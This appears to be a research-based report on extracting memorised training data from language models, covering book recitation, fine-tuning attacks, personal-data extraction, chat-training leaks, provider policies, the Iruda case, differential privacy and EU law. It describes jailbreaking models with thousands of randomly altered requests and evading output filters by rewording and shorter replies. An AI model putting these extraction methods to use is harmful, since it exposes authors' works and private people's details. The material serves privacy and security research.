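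The researchers worked in two phases. In the first, they gave the model part of a book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and asked for an exact continuation. They moved to the second phase only if the reply contained an unbroken match covering at least 60% of the rest of the opening. Gemini and Grok complied without a jailbreak. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request, up to 10,000, until one succeeded. In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused, announced the end of the book or reached a limit on the number of requests.

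The replies contained small errors, so the researchers needed a measure that tolerates them without counting coincidences. Their program finds every run of words that the output and the book share, in the same order. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and drops any that are still shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs if no more than ten words separate them, and drops any shorter than 100 words. If m is the number of matching words left and B is the number of words in the book, then

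near-verbatim recall = m / B

For example, two matching runs of 60 words with one changed word between them count as 120 words, while a single run of 60 words counts as zero. The measure therefore misses some real copying but is very unlikely to count text the model had not memorised.

The table shows the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Attempts needed for the jailbreak | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the second phase |
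|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No jailbreak | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No jailbreak | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok produced most of the book on request, without a jailbreak. Claude refused until it was jailbroken, then produced nearly the whole book. GPT-4.1 started to refuse again at the end of the first chapter. The researchers extracted more of the books they tested when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is therefore partly a result of its refusals and does not measure how much it had memorised.

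This book is an extreme case. Most of the experiments with in-copyright books had a recall of 10% or less, even though the researchers had mostly picked books they knew Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. But Claude produced more than 94% of three other books: *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models got past the first phase with that novel, or with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel they could have seen in training.

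Ahmed and colleagues do not rank the models by risk. They adjusted the settings for each one and mostly reported the single run that extracted the most, so a lower figure doesn't mean that a model is safer. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, and the method still worked on some of the systems when they checked again on 9 December. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The experiment matters mainly because it shows how hard it can be to check extracted text, since hardly anyone would pay $120 for a slightly faulty copy of a novel that bookshops sell for much less. When GPT-4.1 failed to reproduce *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote its own opening with the same characters and similar events. Recall was 0%, but a reader without the book could easily have mistaken the text for the original. Someone trying to extract a private document would have the same problem, with no published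 copy to compare the output with.

### Extraction by fine-tuning

Companies such as OpenAI and Google offer fine-tuning as a service, which trains an existing model further on a customer's own examples. Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead of its context, but it can also undo the model's chat behaviour, and a few examples are enough.

In the 2025 version of their study, Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 passages that they had previously extracted from it, to teach it to continue text again. This cost about $3. They then gave it random snippets of Wikipedia. The share of its output that consisted of long copies rose from 0.08% to about 17%, not counting text from the fine-tuning examples. For GPT-4, the share rose from 0.6% to about 11%. They also gave the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo the openings of excerpts from published books. It continued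 4% of them exactly for at least 50 tokens, although nobody outside OpenAI knew how many of those books it had trained on.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, a task that resembles ordinary writing assistance, then gave them summaries of other books. After training only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors, in runs of up to about 460 words. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect, but training on machine-written stories had much less. The researchers concluded that training on real books reactivates text the models had memorised earlier.

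The long runs support that conclusion. The paper's headline percentages are weaker evidence because they include the five-word matches that Cooper criticises, and a later version of the paper shows how much these matter. In the experiments with unrelated authors, the models reproduced 48.5% of a book on average by the five-word measure. But 76.6% of the counted words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Multiplying 48.5% by 5.6% suggests that the long runs covered only about 3% of a typical book. They covered much more of a few popular books, including 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* with GPT-4o.

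In the September 2026 reply, Cooper also criticises the lack of a test on books published after the models were trained. The detailed summaries supply names, events and distinctive words in the right order, so a capable model may produce a short phrase from the book without having memorised it. GPT-4o fine-tuned on machine-written stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Liu and colleagues had called that result near zero, and Cooper points out that the same score can't also mean that a model has memorised a fifth of a book.

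The later version adds comparisons with unrelated books, which put the rate of chance matches well below the main results. This partly answers Cooper, but the summaries may still have revealed some of the wording. A test on new books, with summaries of those books, would settle the question.

Cooper's practical objection is stronger. Nobody could read a book from these results, because the fragments are scattered through 100 outputs for each excerpt. An attacker would already need the book, both to write the summaries and to put the fragments in order. Cooper estimates that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, even with a bulk discount.

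### Confusing a model into reciting

The repeated-word attack worked without anyone knowing quite why. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a sign that a model is about to recite training text. They measured its uncertainty about each next token as

H = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u)

where p(u) is the probability of token u and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the model is certain of the next token, H is 0 bits, and if eight tokens are equally likely, it is 3 bits. When Llama 2 70B drifted away from repeating a word, a sustained rise in uncertainty came before the memorised text. In one case, the text that followed was the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd".

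This suggests that a model may fall back on text it has memorised well when its context gives it little guidance. Ko and colleagues do not claim that confusion alone is enough, since it can also produce nonsense. To test this, they used the model's weights to search for meaningless strings of tokens that keep its uncertainty high. They gave 500 such strings to each model and counted the outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of public training text.

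For Llama 2 70B, 22.2% of outputs contained a copy, compared with 10.8% for random tokens and 0.2% for the repeated-word attack. Chat models were much more resistant. The researchers first had to weaken them by fine-tuning them on questions paired with wrong answers, and even then only 2.8% to 6.0% of outputs contained an exact copy. For Llama 3 70B, the share rose to 18.8% when up to ten of the 50 tokens could differ.

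The method needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers left out the usual chat template. They acknowledge that it does not apply directly to ChatGPT or Gemini. The results are better evidence of what downloadable models have memorised than of what a chatbot's users can obtain.

### Personal details from web pages

Extracting someone's phone number is more worrying than extracting a novel. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would complete personal details from English web pages. They gave each model the 200 tokens preceding each detail and counted only exact answers. They then repeated the test with those tokens translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German. The table shows the results for two of the seven models, both of which anyone can download: GPT-J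 6B, which was trained mostly on English text, and Llama 3.2 3B, which is multilingual.

| Detail | Number tested | GPT-J, English | GPT-J, French | Llama 3.2, English | Llama 3.2, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 4,695 | 726 | 121 | 329 | 195 |
| Twitter usernames | 9,005 | 1,020 | 426 | 548 | 492 |
| Phone numbers | 3,000 | 495 | 18 | 388 | 111 |

The researchers searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no copies, so the models had probably not seen them in training. They conclude that a model can link a memorised detail to a passage in another language, and that companies should not test for leaks only in English. That advice is sensible, but some of the correct answers may not come from memory. A username or email address is often easy to guess from a person's name, which the 200 tokens may already contain. Phone numbers are much harder to guess,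 and models recovered them least often from translations.

The attack needs something very close to the original wording. When the researchers paraphrased the English text, the models revealed only about a quarter to a third as many usernames and email addresses. Paraphrasing it in another language reduced the count to about a tenth of the original. An attacker who has the exact text before a phone number can usually read the number on the same page. The attack would be more useful if the owner had since removed the number, or if it were blacked out in the attacker's copy.

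All seven models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and none was a commercial chatbot with filters. Larger models tend to memorise more, but Nazare and colleagues' results don't show how often a chatbot would reveal such details.

### What an attacker has to know already

The attacks in these studies fall into two groups. Some produce training text without letting the attacker choose it. Others target a particular text, but the attacker has to supply its opening, a detailed summary or the words just before the missing detail. Neither kind is like asking a chatbot for a stranger's file. Ahmed and colleagues could ask for *1984* because they knew that the book existed and how it began, but someone who wants a stranger's unpublished letter usually won't know that it exists or how it begins.

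Most of the text that came out was also famous or widely copied. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads, a book review site, and the share of the book that their method counted as reproduced. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Text does not have to be famous to come out, since the repeated-word attack also produced contact details of people who were not public figures. But those details were on the public web too, and the attackers had not been looking for those people.

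### Refusals, filters and deduplication

Companies can try to prevent extraction before they train the model, before the model writes the text, and after it has written it.

The first method of preventing extraction is to train the model to refuse. This stops casual requests, and GPT-4.1 repeatedly went back to refusing even after a successful jailbreak. But refusals are inconsistent. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 sometimes complied with the exact request it had refused earlier. Grok 3 did not refuse to continue *1984* until the 24th request, when it had already reproduced part of the book.

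An output filter can check answers against protected texts, as well as against retrieved passages. Gemini had such a filter for protected texts, and sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice that the answer would have recited existing material. Liu and colleagues encountered this filter when testing several well-known novels, and it lowered some of Gemini's scores. Ahmed and colleagues got past it by changing the request and the settings, and they avoided other companies' filters by asking for shorter replies. A filter that checks each short reply separately can fail to detect a book extracted across hundreds of them.

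A filter can recognise memorised text only if it has something to compare it with. Liu and colleagues infer that Google must keep copies of the books, though it could store digital fingerprints of short passages instead. A filter that checked answers only against a list of popular books would miss the forum post in which Anna described her epilepsy, but one that checked them against the entire training set could catch an exact copy of her post. Nasr and colleagues' index shows that nine terabytes of text can be searched this way, but doing so for every answer would cost more. The filter would also have to let through the many phrases that people legitimately share, such as standard software licences.

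Deduplication removes repeated text from the training data so that the model memorises less, but it does not always help as much as expected. Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained with and without deduplication. Copied text made up 0.55% of the output of the larger ordinary model and 0.60% of the output of its deduplicated counterpart. For the smaller models, the figures were 0.45% and 0.58%. One possible reason is that deduplication often removes whole documents that are nearly identical, so a poem or a licence that appears inside thousands of different pages stays in the data.

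For models that anyone can download, the choice of training data matters most, because users who run the model themselves can leave out the filter and remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The developer can't stop them from extracting text that the model has memorised, but fine-tuning won't recover text that the developer kept out of the training data.

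## Whether one user's chats can be learned and repeated to another

Most large AI companies now train on some of their customers' conversations, which opens a slow route from one user to another. Suppose that Anna tells a chatbot about her epilepsy and mentions that her employer doesn't know. Months later, the provider trains a new model on a batch of chats that includes hers, and Ben gets her words in an answer. For this to happen, five conditions must all hold:

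1. The provider trains on chats from Anna's type of account.
2. Her words survive the removal of personal information.
3. The model memorises them, although she may have written them only once.
4. Ben enters a prompt that brings them out.
5. No refusal or output filter stops the answer.

The chance of a leak is the chance of the first condition multiplied by the chance of each later one, given that the earlier ones hold. If any of these chances is zero, a leak is impossible. A provider's terms usually settle the first, but outsiders have only indirect evidence about the others, so any single figure for the overall chance would be a guess.

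### Who trains on chats

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 policy documents from six US companies, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's written policies did not mention this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may use conversations and submitted files to improve its AI models.

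Anthropic had been the exception, training on a chat only if the user had explicitly agreed. On 28 August, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that users of the Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow training on their chats, and gave existing users until 8 October to decide. Anthropic describes this as giving people a choice, but *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that Anthropic may train on chats unless the user opts out.

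The table gives the terms for consumer accounts. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies' own pages, and the others come mostly from King and colleagues. Some details may have changed since these sources were written.

| Provider and date of terms | Trains on chats by default? | Can users opt out? | Uploaded files | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2026 | Yes | Yes, for new chats | May train on them | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions |
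| Anthropic, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out |
| Google, May 2025 | Yes | Yes, in the activity settings | May train on them | 18 months by default |
| Microsoft, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Excludes their contents | A limited time |
| Meta, May 2025 | Yes | No clear way | Unclear | As long as Meta needs them |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Apparently | Not specified | Apparently trains on them | No fixed limit |

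These periods have exceptions. Google kept chats for three years if its human reviewers had read them, and Mireshghallah and Li point out that users could not remove these chats by deleting their activity. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for legal or security reasons, or if it has already separated the chat from the user's account and removed identifying details.

Business accounts usually have more protective terms. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT or from its API. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to Claude for Work, its government and education services, or API use, including through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A contract that an employee pastes into a company account therefore normally does not meet the first condition, but it may if the employee uses a personal account.

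Businesses that use OpenAI's API can still choose to share their inputs and outputs for training, and according to Mireshghallah and Li, OpenAI has offered free usage in return. Someone who chats with an app built by one of these businesses may have no way of knowing that it agreed to share. Excluding data from training also works only if the provider respects the exclusion, and some model hosts apparently did not respect requests for zero retention.

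Opting out of training has limits that users could easily miss. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the opt-out covers only new conversations. If a user who has opted out rates an answer thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for sharing a full working environment, and changing the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

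Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training. But deleting a conversation can't remove what an existing model has already learned from it, so Anna's best protection is to opt out of training before she starts chatting.

### Removing names and numbers

OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. In the policies that King and colleagues examined, Microsoft listed names, phone numbers, postal and email addresses, and account identifiers among the details it removes before training. None of these statements includes an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much personal information gets through.

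Such filters do make mistakes. Scatter Lab, a South Korean chatbot company, published about 1,700 sentences from users' conversations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Asia Economy quotes the company admitting that its automatic filter had missed some identifying details.

Even a filter that catches every name can leave a person recognisable. If Anna writes that she is the only dentist on her island and had a seizure last week, her neighbours can recognise her without her name. King and colleagues point out that a conversation about health may reveal how someone caught a disease as well as the fact that they have it, and that a model can work out more from the surrounding details.

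The filter also affects the fourth condition. If the provider has replaced Anna's name with a blank, a colleague who types her name is no longer supplying the text that came before her confession, and would have to guess some other part of what she wrote.

### Memorising a conversation that happened once

A model rarely memorises text that occurs only once in its training data. Mireshghallah and Li consider the risk of memorisation overrated for the first, largest stage of training, at least for text that appears fewer than four times. They are more worried about later stages, in which developers use smaller datasets, go through them more times, and often include users' conversations.

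A chat that took place once may also produce many training examples. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, explain how this happens with bots that take bookings. The developer splits each conversation into turns, and each example contains everything the user has asked for so far. In a conversation of n turns, a detail that first comes up in turn i therefore appears in

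n − i + 1

examples, unless the user changes it. With ten turns, an opening request appears ten times. Three passes over the data would show it to the model 30 times. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on each conversation as a whole to avoid this repetition.

To test what such a bot reveals, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on MultiWOZ, a public collection of 8,438 conversations about restaurants, trains and other bookings. At every turn, the bot writes a structured summary of the request, with details such as the restaurant, time, number of guests and phone number. They tried to extract these summaries because training teaches the bot to produce them but not the user's sentences.

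The researchers first had the bot generate 10,000 summaries without giving it any clues, and ranked them by how likely each was to come from the training data. At best, 42 of the top 100 matched a training conversation. When they gave the bot part of a real summary and asked for the rest, the best result was over 70%. An attacker who knows that someone is taking a certain train might use this second method to find out the rest of the trip.

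However, the percentages overstate the danger. A summary counted as correct if it matched any part of any summary in the training data, so "Train on Friday, two people" would pass, though anyone could guess it. Before the ranking, the correct summaries obtained without a clue contained fewer than two details on average. The attack also requires the probabilities of possible next tokens, which some services hide, and the better results required part of the real record.

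General chatbots can reproduce users' questions as well as answers. Developers put special markers around each message when they train a model to chat. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that come before a user's message. The model then wrote a question and an answer, and many of these closely resembled examples from its chat training.

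Very few of the 100,000 outputs were exact copies, and hardly any reached the usual threshold of 90% similarity in wording. The researchers found at least ten times as many matches when they compared meanings instead. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options.

A near-copy like this may be as useful to a rival developer as the original. Barbero and colleagues trained another model on about 930,000 extracted examples, and it did about as well on most tests as one trained on the real data. Exact wording matters more for Anna's privacy, because a phone number with different digits isn't hers. But a paraphrase of her diagnosis would still expose her if it included enough detail to identify her.

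Open-Reasoner-Zero learned to solve problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and gives no obvious reason to memorise the questions. It still reproduced some questions word for word. The training raised the probability of some from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, which would reduce the average number of tries an attacker needs from 100 billion to about 100,000. This is a reason to doubt that training a model only to write replies keeps users' messages safe.

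Both studies show that models can memorise data from later training, but they used public datasets, so they did not expose anyone's private chats. Barbero and colleagues' method also requires the attacker to control the markers, which commercial chatbots add automatically. An attacker might be able to imitate them, but the researchers did not test this.

### What Ben would have to type

If the model has memorised Anna's words, Ben still has to write a prompt that makes it repeat them. He could do so by accident, but most prompts are unrelated to her conversation. A deliberate attacker needs some of her wording, which a friend or an employer is more likely to know than a stranger.

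Refusal training may then stop the model from answering. According to King and colleagues, Anthropic trains its models not to repeat personal data from their training text "even if prompted". A jailbreak could get past that training, so it can help with the last two conditions but not the first three, because the provider chooses the data, filters it and trains the model before anyone types a prompt.

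An output filter could also catch an exact copy, but only if the provider checks answers against the training chats. If the answer gets through, Ben still can't confirm that it is real. If the provider removed Anna's name before training, he also doesn't know whose words they are.

### Iruda's stored replies

Scatter Lab's chatbot Iruda, also known as Lee Luda, gave people's private details to strangers. Kim (2021) reported in *The Korea Times* that its answers had begun to include names, addresses and bank account numbers. These details belonged to users of another of the company's apps, who had submitted conversations from KakaoTalk, a South Korean messaging service, to get dating advice.

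This sounds like a model repeating its training data, and Scatter Lab had trained the model on the messages. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people to develop the model, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses.

But the commission also found that Scatter Lab had put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database of replies and had programmed Iruda to answer by selecting one of them. The private text therefore most likely came from this database rather than from anything the model had memorized. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports the same findings.

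With this design, the chatbot could repeat a message that one woman had sent only once, word for word, whenever it seemed to fit the conversation. The model didn't have to memorise the message, and the user didn't need a jailbreak or any part of the original text. Chatbots that generate their answers token by token don't work this way, so although Iruda clearly shows the danger of reusing private messages, it is weak evidence of what a modern model's weights would reveal.

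Scatter Lab decided to discard both the Iruda chatbot's database and its trained model, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. Deleting only the database would have removed the direct source but left whatever the model had memorised. A class action over the use of the messages led to a judgment in June 2025, which Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists as under appeal.

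### Leaks of real chats

The real chat exposures that Mireshghallah and Li describe also had causes other than memorisation. In January 2025, security researchers found an open DeepSeek database with over a million lines of logs, including chat history. A breach at OmniGPT the following month exposed more than 34 million messages. In July, a flaw in Meta's chatbot let users see other people's prompts and answers. Shared links made more than 370,000 Grok conversations public.

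None of these is a confirmed case of a major chatbot reciting one user's private chat to another from its weights, but that doesn't mean it has never happened. Such a leak would be harder to notice than an open database, and a user who received a few sentences of someone else's chat would probably think the model had written them. On present evidence, leaks through training are possible but much less well documented than ordinary breaches.

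### Differential privacy

Filters and refusals reduce the risk by an amount that nobody can state exactly. **Differential privacy** is a way of training that puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model. Let D be the training data and D′ the same data without one record. Training includes random steps, so the same data can produce different models. Write M(D) for the model that results from D. For every set S of possible models, the guarantee is

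P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

S could be the set of all models that recite Anna's message. Including her record in the training data can raise the probability of getting such a model to at most e^ε times what it would be without her record, plus a tiny δ. The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn about her from the model.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) presents an open model with one billion parameters that Google trained this way from the start. It has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose that one record contains a random 12-digit number. A model that had never seen the record would produce the number in one attempt with a chance of 10⁻¹². With the record included, the chance is at most

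7.4 × 10⁻¹² + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one in 8.5 billion. The limit holds for any prompt, including a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet, because it applies to the weights themselves.

To do this, the training software works out how each record would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It adds up the changes from a large batch, about 518,000 records for VaultGemma, then adds random noise before updating the model. A pattern that thousands of records share, such as a rule of grammar, stands out from the noise. Hardly any other record changes the weights in the same way as Anna's phone number, so the noise mostly hides its effect.

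Google ran the standard extraction test on about a million samples of the training data and detected no memorised text, even when it counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. If the samples are representative, the true memorisation rate is probably below three in a million.

The guarantee has an important limit. A record in VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or even a whole document. Someone whose text fills several sequences gets a weaker guarantee, and so does someone whose text appears several times. Google's data could include the same document up to seven times. For seven sequences, the general rule multiplies ε by seven, and the factor rises from 7.4 to

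e¹⁴ ≈ 1,200,000

while δ grows too. The actual leakage may be far smaller than this worst case, but the proof no longer promises much. To protect Anna properly, a provider would have to treat all of her chats together as one record.

This protection makes the model much less capable. The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and of GPT-2, an older and slightly larger model from OpenAI.

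| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts the loss at roughly five years of progress. Some of the gap may have other causes, since VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. The loss also affects accuracy when the model writes freely. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma's average score for factual accuracy on science topics was 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. A model may thus be more likely to invent a record if it is less able to reveal a real one.

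Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, explain that differential privacy requires either a large loss of quality or a very large dataset. They propose a weaker guarantee that limits only the chance that someone reconstructs a listed secret. In their tests, it needed about an eighth as much noise as differential privacy. But they designed it for a company that trains on its own documents and can decide which secrets matter most. They consider differential privacy appropriate when the data belongs to other people, as users' chats do.

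A provider could also train the main model normally and use differential privacy only in the later stage that includes the chats. The VaultGemma team warns that this leaves the original web data unprotected and could create a false sense of security. Anna's forum post would still be at risk, but the privacy guarantee would cover her chats if they were used only in that later stage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's explanations of how they train on chats mention filtering but not differential privacy.

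### When a model counts as anonymous

In the European Union, the law on personal data does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters whether a model still holds details about the people in its training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed this in December 2024. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

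- that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. They decide case by case, and a model that anyone can download may need to withstand more attacks than a model that only a company's employees can access.

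Refusals and output filters carry limited weight under this test. They can make it harder to obtain data through queries, but the Board recognises that they may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model. It lists differential privacy among the methods that can reduce the risk during training. It also warns that withstanding known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. This caution is sensible because new attacks can be unexpected, as the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT was.

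If a developer trains a model unlawfully on personal data but can then show that the model is anonymous, the Board considers that the data protection law does not cover the model's later operation. If the developer can't show that it took effective measures to anonymise the model, a regulator may find that it failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The Board did not put a number on "insignificant", but it required the likelihood to be insignificant for *any* person in the training data. A low average rate of memorisation is therefore not enough if the model can output Anna's messages. Even VaultGemma's proof doesn't by itself show that the model meets the Board's test, because the proof limits what the model can reveal about a sequence of 1,024 tokens, while the test is about a person.
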